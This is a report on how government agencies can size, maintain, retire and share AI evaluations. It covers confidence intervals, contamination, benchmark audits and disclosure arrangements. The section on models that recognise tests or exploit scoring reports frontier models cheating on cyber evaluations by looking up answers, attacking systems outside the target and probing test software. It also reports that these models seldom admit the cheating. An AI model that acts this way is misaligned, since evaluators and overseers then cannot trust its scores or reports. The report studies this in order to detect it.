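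Such a system would let agencies use real discharge letters instead of altered ones, and let a bank regulator test a model on actual loan files. NIST also wants to use the research to measure effects on productivity, which requires data from real workplaces.

A developer that submitted hundreds of slightly different models could gradually work out, from the scores alone, what earns a high score on the hidden items, so the data's owner should limit the number of runs.

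Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The institutes found the faults in their joint tests by reading one another's transcripts, which a sealed system prevents. The hospital could first run 20 invented letters and let everyone read the transcripts, which would expose most errors in the prompt, the tools and the scoring. For the real letters, a pharmacist at the hospital would need permission to read a sample of the model's drafts and report the kinds of fault she finds without revealing any patient's details. Without her report, a score of 60 per cent could mean that the model is bad at medicines lists or that the software gave it the wrong file.

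## How many test items are enough, and when to retire a test

Chance affects a score even when every agency runs the test the same way. A model that gets 60 per cent of the hospital's discharge letters right might get 55 or 65 per cent right on another, equally hard set. Before acting on a score, an agency needs to know how large this error could be. It also needs to know whether the test still works, because it may have leaked since last year, or the best models may now all get nearly full marks.

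Official guidance on test size and retirement is incomplete. The international network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results. NIST took comments on AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmarks, until 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. In February 2026 it published the final version of a more technical report, AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as that report is titled (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), compares ways of calculating error using results from 22 frontier models. NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801, a separate draft guide to uplift studies, until 22 February 2027.

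### How little ten attempts can prove

On UK AISI's simulated company network, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. The success rate seems to have doubled. To see how far luck could explain the difference, testers can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for each result, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit what they saw. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

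(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Three successes in 10 give an interval of about 11 to 60 per cent, and six give about 31 to 83 per cent, so the two overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of results directly, gives a p-value of about 0.37. This means that if the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37 per cent of such comparisons.

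The later version may well be better, since it also finished a second network that the earlier one had failed to finish. But the testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 30 and 60 per cent (80 per cent power). At the $350 per attempt estimated earlier, that would cost about $14,000 a version.

Measuring rare events takes far more runs. If testers see no violations in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 500 violations a month for an agency whose agent processes 50,000 claims a month. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to 50 a month.

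### More items or more runs of each item

The benefits office in the first worked example ran 50 items five times each and got a score of 0.82, with a standard error of 0.042. If it can do more runs, it has to choose between repeating the same items and writing new ones.

The answer depends on where the variation comes from. Some rules are harder to explain than others, and the model also gives better and worse explanations of the same rule. If each explanation simply passes or fails, the variance of a single run is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. The spread in the office's results implies that about 0.076 of this comes from differences between rules (B) and 0.072 from inconsistency on the same rule (W). With n items and m runs of each, the standard error is √((B + W/m)/n):

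| Items | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.030 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.024 |

Testing each rule 20 times instead of five hardly reduces the error, because the office still has items for only 50 rules. Spreading the same 250 runs over 250 rules would cut the error by more than 40%, but someone would have to write the other 200 items.

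These errors apply if the office wants to know how the model would do on similar rules in general. If the scheme had only those 50 rules, the differences between them would no longer count as sampling error. The standard error would fall to √(W/nm), or 0.017, and the 95 per cent interval would narrow from 0.74–0.90 to about 0.79–0.85. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, warns that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A report should therefore state whether its interval describes the fixed benchmark or the wider population.

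Two tasks with the same average score can need different changes to make their results more precise. In one public benchmark, a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. NIST found that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but that their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions. A tester with money to spare should therefore write more table questions and run the logic questions more often.

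AI 800-3 separates these two sources of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. The method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, much like the school-examination method behind CAISI's combined score. It gives narrower intervals than simple averages but relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check. The difficulty estimates are also useful by themselves. On a set of science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the questions' difficulty for the models and the question writers' own difficulty ratings.

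Repeated runs are more important when an agency needs a model to succeed every time. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing a payment correctly. It has a 77 per cent chance of succeeding in all five test runs, and a tester who concluded from this that it always succeeds would expect 60 correct payments in a row. The actual chance of that is about 5 per cent. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes estimating the spread of success rates across all the tasks together, so that one lucky record has less effect on the estimate. With 10 runs per task, this method cut the average error in predicting success over 60 runs from 12 percentage points to about 5. On two of the three datasets, it did not improve predictions of success over the number of runs already made, or fewer.

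### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. The long-document test in the common core might have 400 questions on 40 documents, ten for each. If a document is badly organised, the model may get most of the ten questions about it wrong, so the tenth question adds less information than the first.

Testers can allow for correlation between results in the same group by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 400 questions give about as much information as 108 independent ones. For a model that scores 90 per cent, this increases the margin of error from about 3 points to nearly 6. At the same correlation, 200 questions on 100 documents would give more information, equivalent to about 154 independent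 questions.

Answers to the same question under different conditions also form a group. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated prompts with web search on and off, and included a separate term for each prompt in its analysis. Without that term, the analysis would have treated repeated answers to one question as if they came from different questions.

### Comparing two models on the same items

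A buyer often wants to choose between models with similar scores. Suppose one model's true success rate is 70 per cent and another's is 75 per cent. If testers give each model a separate random set of items, the number they need for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the difference of 0.05, V is the sum of the two variances (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.40), and 0.84 is the value for 80 per cent power. The answer is about 1,250 items per model. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

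Giving both models the same items is much more efficient, because neither model then gets a harder set. Only the items on which one model succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. If the models disagree on 15 per cent of the items, V falls to 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and the usual formula for paired results gives about 470 shared items. On average, the models would disagree on about 70 of these, with the better model succeeding on 47 and the worse one on 23. If they disagreed on 30 per cent, the test would need about 940 items, so testers should estimate the rate of disagreement in a small trial before deciding how many to write.

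Agencies that share a suite get this benefit only if they keep the result for each item. If CAISI tests one model and GSA tests another, and they exchange only averages, they cannot pair the results and would need the 1,250 items.

DualChem's 600 questions are enough to distinguish its best model, which scored about 67 per cent, from the average of 50 per cent. If the questions are independent, the margin of error at 67 per cent is just under 4 points, so a second model at 65 per cent might be just as good. To find out, a health agency would have to look at the questions the two models answered differently.

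### False alarms from many modules

An agency that uses ten independent modules, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm for a model that is below every threshold.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the ten modules, so that each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The chance of any false alarm then falls back to about 5 per cent, but a module that caught 80 per cent of dangerous models would now catch only about 46 per cent. Testers can do better by keeping the original cut-off and using fresh items to rerun any module that raises an alarm. If the two runs make independent errors, each module has a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent, or 2.5 per cent for all ten, and catches 64 per cent of dangerous models. The fresh items take work to write, but testers use them only after an alarm.

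A ministry that looks for trends across dozens of measures may be able to tolerate a few mistakes. It can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. With ten results, testers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.008 and 0.012 and the rest are above 0.05, all three count as findings, whereas dividing the 5 per cent equally among the ten results would leave only the first. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied this method to its main comparisons and labelled the others exploratory. Agencies should decide which comparisons are the main ones before they see the results, or they will be tempted to promote whichever came out well.

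### How a sound test goes bad

More items reduce chance errors, but they don't repair a test that measures the wrong thing. Five problems can spoil one after it goes into use:

| Problem | How it shows | What to do | Which old scores to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | New models do better on old items than on fresh ones of equal difficulty | Replace the exposed items | Those of models trained before the leak |
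| Faulty items | Strong models fail items that weaker models pass, or experts reject the official answer | Repair or remove the items | All, after marking the stored logs again |
| Saturation | The best models bunch together near the top | Write harder items | All |
| Recognition of the test | Behaviour changes when testers remove the signs of a test | Make the tasks more realistic | Capability scores with caution; low rates of misbehaviour only as minimum estimates |
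| Exploited scoring | A transcript contains a success without the intended work | Close the loophole and run the item again | Those that survive a reading of the transcripts |

Contamination is difficult to prove from a single score. Suppose a new model scores 85 per cent on 200 public items and 70 per cent on 200 fresh ones. The fresh items may be harder, so testers should run an older model that was trained before the public items appeared. If it scores 60 per cent on the public items and 58 per cent on the fresh ones, difficulty accounts for about 2 points of the new model's gap and contamination may account for the other 13. Treating all four scores as independent gives that 13-point estimate a 95 per cent interval from near 0 to about 26 points. Analysing the results item by item would usually narrow the interval.

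### The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models. The benchmark contains 500 software repair tasks, which a program grades by running tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, then withdrew its support 18 months later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

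The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 138 tasks (27.6 per cent of the total) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions.

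If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score on the benchmark would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. A model that scored 80.9 per cent could then have solved about 97 per cent of the sound tasks. Contamination complicates this estimate, because a model that remembers the original repair may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct repairs. The benchmark could therefore measure memory more than skill on the tasks that still separated the leading models.

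OpenAI's audit concentrated on items that models failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept bad work. An agency should also check a random sample of the items that models pass. Otherwise each round of repairs will tend to raise the scores, whether or not the increase is warranted.

In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed, the estimate covers the 731 public tasks, so about 220 are broken. One of the four kinds of fault is tests that accept only one particular implementation. An agency that had moved its cut-off to the new benchmark on OpenAI's advice would have had to move it again within the year.

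Mathematics tests can also contain many errors, even though a problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

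### Saturation and the useful life of a test

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set (97.6 per cent) in September 2026. It then solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

These two scores allow a rough estimate of how long such a test is useful. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from about 0.05 to 41 in 14 months. If they grew by the same factor every month, roughly 1.6, the best score would pass 10 per cent in the second month, 50 per cent in the sixth or seventh, and 90 per cent towards the end of the eleventh. The test would then separate the leading models well for about nine months.

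Corrections to the problem set between the two scores may explain part of the increase. But if the first model would have scored 8 per cent on a corrected set, the useful period would only rise from nine months to ten. More importantly, the estimate rests on two scores, progress comes in jumps when developers release new models, and progress may be slower in other subjects.

A slow rise in scores doesn't prove that a test can still measure progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only 6 points in six months, which made it seem that the test would stay useful for years, but the models may have been running out of tasks that were possible to pass.

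If specialists need six months to write a replacement, they have to start before the old test is saturated. On the FrontierMath curve, that means when the best model scores about 34 per cent. Starting at 30 per cent would leave a little time to run both tests together. The budget for a hard test should therefore include its replacement from the beginning.

Adding items of the same difficulty is a poor way to distinguish between models that score near the top of the scale. Telling 97 per cent from 98 would take about 3,800 items per model if the testers gave each model a separate set.

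### Models that recognise a test or exploit its scoring

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or perform worse than it can. Testers can look for this by running matched pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent works for an invented company and finds a file called "flag.txt". In the other, the company has years of ordinary emails and the file has a dull name. If the agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the artificial runs and 3 per cent of the realistic ones, the realistic figure is the better guide to real use. Testers would need about 765 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and perhaps a few more, because this estimate uses a normal approximation, which is rough for rare events.

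Matching scores don't rule out recognition, because the model may have recognised both versions. If an agency will supply logs from real use, testers should therefore check a low rate of misbehaviour against them.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined tried to cheat in cyber tests. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The institute used an AI monitor that may have missed some attempts, so its rates are minimum estimates.

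Cheating can raise a score considerably. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15 per cent. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later fixes in the history of the code they were repairing.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. In an experiment described by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. UK AISI found no such trend and thinks that training methods matter more than capability. The two results come from different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a capable model has less need to cheat on a solvable task.

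Asking a model whether it cheated does not replace reading the transcript. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. CAISI has built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It warns that undetected cheating can invalidate an evaluation, but that the extra checking takes time.

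Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which they catch the model cheating. Suppose a model succeeds in 120 of 200 runs and cheats in 28 of them, including 15 of the successes. Counting every success gives 60 per cent. Treating cheating as failure gives 52.5 per cent, and leaving out all 28 runs gives 61 per cent, partly because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. A security agency wants to know how often the model could do the intended work, which none of these figures quite measures. The testers should close the loophole and repeat the 28 runs. They should also keep the original transcripts, because an agency that plans to give the model access to its own systems needs to know about the attempts to cheat.

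### Versions, linked scores and retirement

Each repair changes the test slightly, and an agency with a cut-off has to know whether a new score means the same as an old one. Three levels of change, fitted to the numbering system described earlier, would cover most cases:

| Change | Example | Version | Treatment of old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correct a faulty marking rule or file name | 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 | Mark the stored logs again; rerun the item if the task itself was faulty |
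| Replacement of up to a fifth of the items | Swap 80 of the 400 document questions | 2.3 to 2.4 | Link the versions through the 320 questions that stayed |
| New design | Add questions that the document doesn't answer | 2.4 to 3.0 | Run both versions on at least five models |

Linking means working out which score on the new version corresponds to a given score on the old one. Suppose three of the five models score 60, 70 and 80 per cent on version 2.4 and 45, 55 and 68 per cent on version 3.0. Each model's odds of success are 1.8 to 1.9 times as high on the old version as on the new one. An old cut-off of 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1) therefore becomes about 62 per cent (odds of about 1.6 to 1). An agency that kept the cut-off at 75 per cent would unintentionally make its rule much more lenient towards dangerous models.

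If the ratio varied a lot from model to model, the two versions would be measuring different abilities, and no conversion would be safe. Contamination can also make the ratio vary, because a new model that has seen the old items will do unusually well on the old version. Testers should therefore calculate the conversion from models that predate any leak, then check whether newer models fit it. They should also run both versions on any model that scores close to the converted cut-off.

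CAISI's combined score already links results from different tests. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that CAISI fitted the score to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and that DeepSeek V4 scored 800, plus or minus 28. The method doesn't need results for every model on every benchmark, so a suite can drop an old test and keep the same scale. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 51 points lower than DeepSeek V4, and if its margin is similar, that gap is only a little larger than the combined margin of 40.

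As a starting rule, agencies could stop using a test for new decisions in any of these cases:

- The best model passes more than 90 per cent of the sound items in two successive rounds.
- A random audit suggests that more than 10 per cent of the items are faulty.
- Fresh items reveal a contamination effect of more than 5 points that chance can't explain.
- Testers find a loophole that they can't close.

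The numbers are judgements. A small audit will often leave the second condition undecided. If auditors check 60 random items and find three faulty ones, the estimated fault rate is 5 per cent, but the interval runs from about 2 to 14 per cent. They should check more items before declaring the test sound.

A faulty or leaked test can return to the suite once it is repaired. A saturated test can stay as a quick minimum requirement, since a hospital can still reject a model that scores 70 per cent when its rivals score 98. A security agency loses more from saturation because it can no longer use the test to show that a new model is below a threshold, and it has to rely on specialists and precautions until the replacement is ready.

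### Secret items or outside scrutiny

Keeping test items private slows contamination. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, and that DualChem's data is held out for this reason. NIST gives the same reason for using blind data in its AI Technology Evaluation.

Keeping test items private means that fewer people can find mistakes in them. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and the set had been in use for well over a year before an update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A government test with that many errors could misclassify models for years if only the people who wrote the items could read them.

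Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it closely. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit for 18 months. Someone has to be given time to check individual items, and a government can pay for that without publishing them.

For a set of 500 harmless items, an agency could publish a random 100 and keep the other 400 secret. Outsiders checking the public items would find the kinds of fault that run through the whole set. A widening gap between public and secret scores would be an early sign of contamination. Two specialists from outside the agency, with no stake in any developer, could answer the secret items before seeing the official answers. At half an hour an item, that would take them 400 hours between them. When the test retires, the agency could publish the remaining items so that others can check the scores it acted on.

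It could not do this with questions about nerve agents, which stay dangerous after the test is retired. Outside reviewers of those questions would need security clearances, and the best candidates may work for another government's testing institute.

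## Passing results between agencies, developers and sector operators

When testers find that a new model can break into a particular remote-access product, they depend on others to remove the danger. The developer has to strengthen the model's safeguards, the product's maker has to write a patch, and the hospitals, banks and water companies that use the product have to install the patch. Each needs a different part of the test result, and only a few should learn exactly how the attack works.

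### Who needs what

A shared suite could start from these terms. The deadlines are suggestions, and the agencies would have to agree on them before testing begins.

| Recipient | Detail it needs | How soon | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Everything, including transcripts and failed runs | At once | Named staff, with clearances for classified items |
| Other security agencies | Scores, method of attack, systems at risk | Within a day of confirming a serious finding | Classified, or named recipients only |
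| Buyers and sector regulators | Scores of the version on sale, kinds of failure, limits of the test | Two weeks; at once if a product in use is dangerous | Officials only, with no secret items or attack methods |
| The model's developer | Transcripts that show how a safeguard failed | Two days | Confidentiality agreement |
| The maker of software that the model broke into | The flaw and the steps to reproduce it | Two days | Private until a patch or an agreed deadline |
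| Operators of hospitals, banks and utilities | The product affected, what to do and by when | As soon as there is something useful to do | Within the sector until the patch is out |
| State and local bodies | The operators' notice, and scores for any model they buy | With the operators | As for operators and buyers |
| Allied governments | Scores, and enough about the method to repeat the test | One week; sooner if they use the same software | No passing on without consent |

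When a model fails on a secret test item, the testers can reproduce the failure on a new item written for the purpose and send the developer only that transcript. This takes a few hours and keeps the secret test usable.

Software makers are getting less time to fix flaws in private, which is a reason to pass results on within two days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws it has reported to software makers. The company reasons that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If a finding took six weeks to pass through three agencies, the flaw could be public before the last of them heard about it. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, including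 software in critical infrastructure.

Operators should get less detail partly because there are so many of them. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a notice before the patch is ready. The chance of at least one leak is then 0.5 per cent with 50 recipients and 39 per cent with 5,000. Anyone who sends a notice that widely should assume attackers will read it.

Cyber-defence agencies already label documents by who may receive them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, red is for named recipients only, amber is for the recipient's organisation and any clients who need to know, green is for the wider community, and clear is for anyone. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and cyber agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, is labelled "clear". Agencies could use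 the same labels on unclassified test reports they send to allies.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs officials to share the classified cyber assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that provision does not mention hospitals, banks, utilities or states. The order also directs CISA to widen these groups' access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could therefore receive a powerful model to defend itself without being told what the tests showed the model could do.

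### A report that another agency can reuse

An agency that did not run a test has to decide whether the result answers its own question. This is a reusable report on an invented model, Model Q, which CAISI tests before release against an invented remote-access program, Product R:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Can Model Q take over a pumping station's computer through Product R without human help? |
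| Model version | Pre-release version of 3 March, running on the developer's computers |
| Access level | Reduced-safeguard version, then the version planned for release |
| Settings | Common core 2.4; 50 million tokens per attempt; standard hacking tools; each attempt starts at the login page |
| Scores (95% interval) | Reduced safeguards: 7 of 20 attempts (18–57%). Release version: 0 of 20 (0–16%). Reduced safeguards, with Product R's "unattended access" feature off: 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
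| Not tested | Product R version 5; networks with active defenders; attempts to get round the release version's safeguards |
| Expires | 1 June, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its tools, or Product R changes |

The NSA would use the first score and GSA the second. The "not tested" field should stop GSA from concluding that the release version is safe, because the testers made only plain requests and a determined attacker would try to get round the refusals. After 1 June, agencies could still use the report to study trends but would need a new test before making a new decision.

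NIST is drafting guidance that might support a common form. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft AI 200-2, 2026) was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages for designing an assessment around one organisation's aims. In the assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, AI systems go through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST asked for comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists, as well as from those who run the tests.

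The main attraction of AI 800-2, NIST's draft benchmark guide, is flexibility, as the title *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) suggests. A hospital could use that flexibility to build a test that fits its wards, but a bank regulator couldn't then assume that the hospital had measured accuracy in the usual way. Agencies that design their tests freely therefore have more reason to fill in the same fields when they report results. Those fields could go into the guide's section on reporting.

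### One finding in four versions

The testers would write up the Model Q finding four times, with less detail each time:

| Version | Readers | Contents | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | The testing team and cleared staff at the NSA and CISA | All 50 transcripts, the working attack, the test items | Anything the software did not log |
| Agency summary | Other agencies in the suite | The reusable report, with a paragraph on the type of attack | The steps of the attack, and with them the means to spot a testing mistake |
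| Notice to operators | Water companies and other users of Product R | "Turn off unattended access in Product R version 4 today. Install the patch as soon as it is available." | The scores, the uncertainty and the model's name |
| Public line, after the patch | Anyone | "Users of Product R should install the latest version, which fixes a serious flaw." | Any sign that an AI model can exploit the flaw by itself |

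The agency summary leaves out the detail needed to spot mistakes in the test. If the testers had left a working password in a file on the simulated network, only someone reading the transcripts would notice. Someone at CISA should therefore read the full record before the agency warns thousands of operators. All four versions should also carry the same reference number, so that if three of the seven successes turned out to depend on the stray password, the testers could send a correction to everyone who had received any version.

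The operators' notice sounds more certain than the evidence justifies. Successes fell from 7 in 20 to 1 in 10 when unattended access was turned off, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. The advice is still sensible for a company that rarely uses the feature. A hospital whose engineers depend on it at night might decide differently, so the notice should include a line such as "This step probably helps, but we have tested it only ten times."

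CISA also has to decide when to send the notice. The flaw itself goes separately to the maker of Product R, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the maker and the finder to disclose a flaw at the same time. An earlier warning gives operators time to protect themselves, but naming the feature shows attackers where to look. CISA should probably wait if the patch is two days away, but if the patch is three months away, CISA should send the notice first, because somebody else's model may find the flaw in the meantime.

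### Legal barriers

Classification can keep a test result from the people who could fix the problem. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) advises developers to prepare for the classified tests by obtaining or maintaining security clearances. A developer's safeguard engineers without clearances might learn only that their model had crossed the threshold. Intelligence agencies often deal with this by writing a less sensitive version of a report below a "tear line" and passing on only that part. Testers could write both parts together, which is quicker than asking someone to declassify a finished report.

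The government must protect developers' trade secrets during early access. If a confidentiality agreement covers only the agency that receives the model, that agency may need the developer's permission to share its findings with another agency. Before testing starts, the agreement should therefore list who will receive each version of the report.

Operators have their own non-disclosure terms. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* advises companies to check whether their terms with customers and third parties would hinder information sharing. For example, a hospital that found a fault in its discharge-letter product might need the vendor's consent to warn another hospital. It could avoid this by negotiating an exception for safety reports when it buys the product.

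A company that shares its requests for legal advice can also lose attorney-client privilege, which usually protects them from disclosure in court. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* advises companies to decide in advance when to involve lawyers and preserve privilege. A bank could keep the test results and its lawyers' opinion of them in separate documents, then share only the results. Even so, a lawyer quoted by Global Finance says companies should assume that regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share.

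The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The act exempts classified material and confidential business information, but a company can't be certain how an agency or a court will apply those exemptions to a particular report. States have their own open-records laws, so a document that a federal agency could withhold may be easier to obtain once a state has a copy.

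The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these worries. According to a guide from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the act gives companies confidentiality and protection from liability and antitrust law when they share cyber threat information or defensive measures. The flaw in Product R and the advice to turn off a feature would probably qualify, but a model's score on chemistry questions almost certainly would not.

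The act's future is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November 2026 that the act would expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. The House had passed an extension to 2035, which 35 business associations supported. In the Senate, Rand Paul wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

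Joint meetings between companies and officials have also lost some of their legal protection. In February the think tank FDD (2026) reported that companies did not know whether ANCHOR, a planned new forum, would offer its predecessor's protections. Agencies that want a lasting exchange of test results should put confidentiality terms in their own contracts, though a contract can't stop a court from ordering disclosure.

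### Direct reports, a register or a clearinghouse

The quickest arrangement is for the agency that ran a test to report directly to whoever needs the result. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a proposal for a much larger CAISI that would give emergency assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council. Direct reporting works less well for routine results. If 12 agencies test models and each pair needs its own agreement, they have to negotiate 66 agreements. The testers may also forget to tell somebody who needs a result, such as an agency that runs Product R at its dams.

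With a central register, each of the 12 agencies would need only one agreement, with the body that runs it. The agencies would file their reports in the common form and could search everyone else's. The closest equivalents for software flaws are NIST's National Vulnerability Database and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. A register suits buyers, who can look up a model before signing a contract, but not urgent findings, because an agency that has no reason to search won't see them.

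A clearinghouse receives findings, checks them, removes duplicates and sends each one to the people who can act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* proposes one for dangerous AI capabilities. Company staff, government testers, independent researchers and others would report to a coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The coordinator would pass each report to working groups of defenders, each led by the agency that knows most about the risk. The Energy Department, for example, could lead on nuclear weapons. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

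The proposal, which draws on *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the bureau would keep receiving reports under a Biden order that President Trump later revoked. It also called for Congress to require reports from developers, and without the order, Congress would have to supply the whole legal basis. The cost estimate is still useful, though. The coordinator's office would need an estimated $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. CAISI's evaluations still number in the dozens, so on that budget experts could read every serious finding.

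*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a different kind of clearinghouse. It would accredit private auditors, assign one to each audit, and pay them through fees from companies that opt in. Agencies would have more reason to trust an auditor's report because the developer could not have picked the auditor, but the clearinghouse would not route urgent findings.

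### What Gold Eagle has done so far

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created by section 2(d) of the order, collects reports of software flaws, including flaws that AI models discover. The order doesn't direct it to handle test results about the models themselves. In the invented case, it would accept a report of the flaw in Product R but not the finding that Model Q can exploit that flaw unaided.

Gold Eagle opened on 14 July 2026 under the Treasury, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. The White House (2026) said the initiative had already begun receiving reports of flaws and ranking them by priority. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, and that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

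In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software behind it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system, VINCE. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that runs the existing version of VINCE, announced that CISA would open a replacement on 17 September and accept reports only there after 17 November.

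At the end of October, CISA official Jay Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Neither the launch statement nor MeriTalk's account gives the number of flaws that Gold Eagle has confirmed or helped to fix. At the federation's lowest figure of $8,000 a report, 200,000 cases would cost $1.6 billion, which helps explain why CISA wants AI to do the first sorting. Gazlay also said that organisations can safely ignore most flaws, so a clearinghouse that forwarded everything would make operators' work harder.

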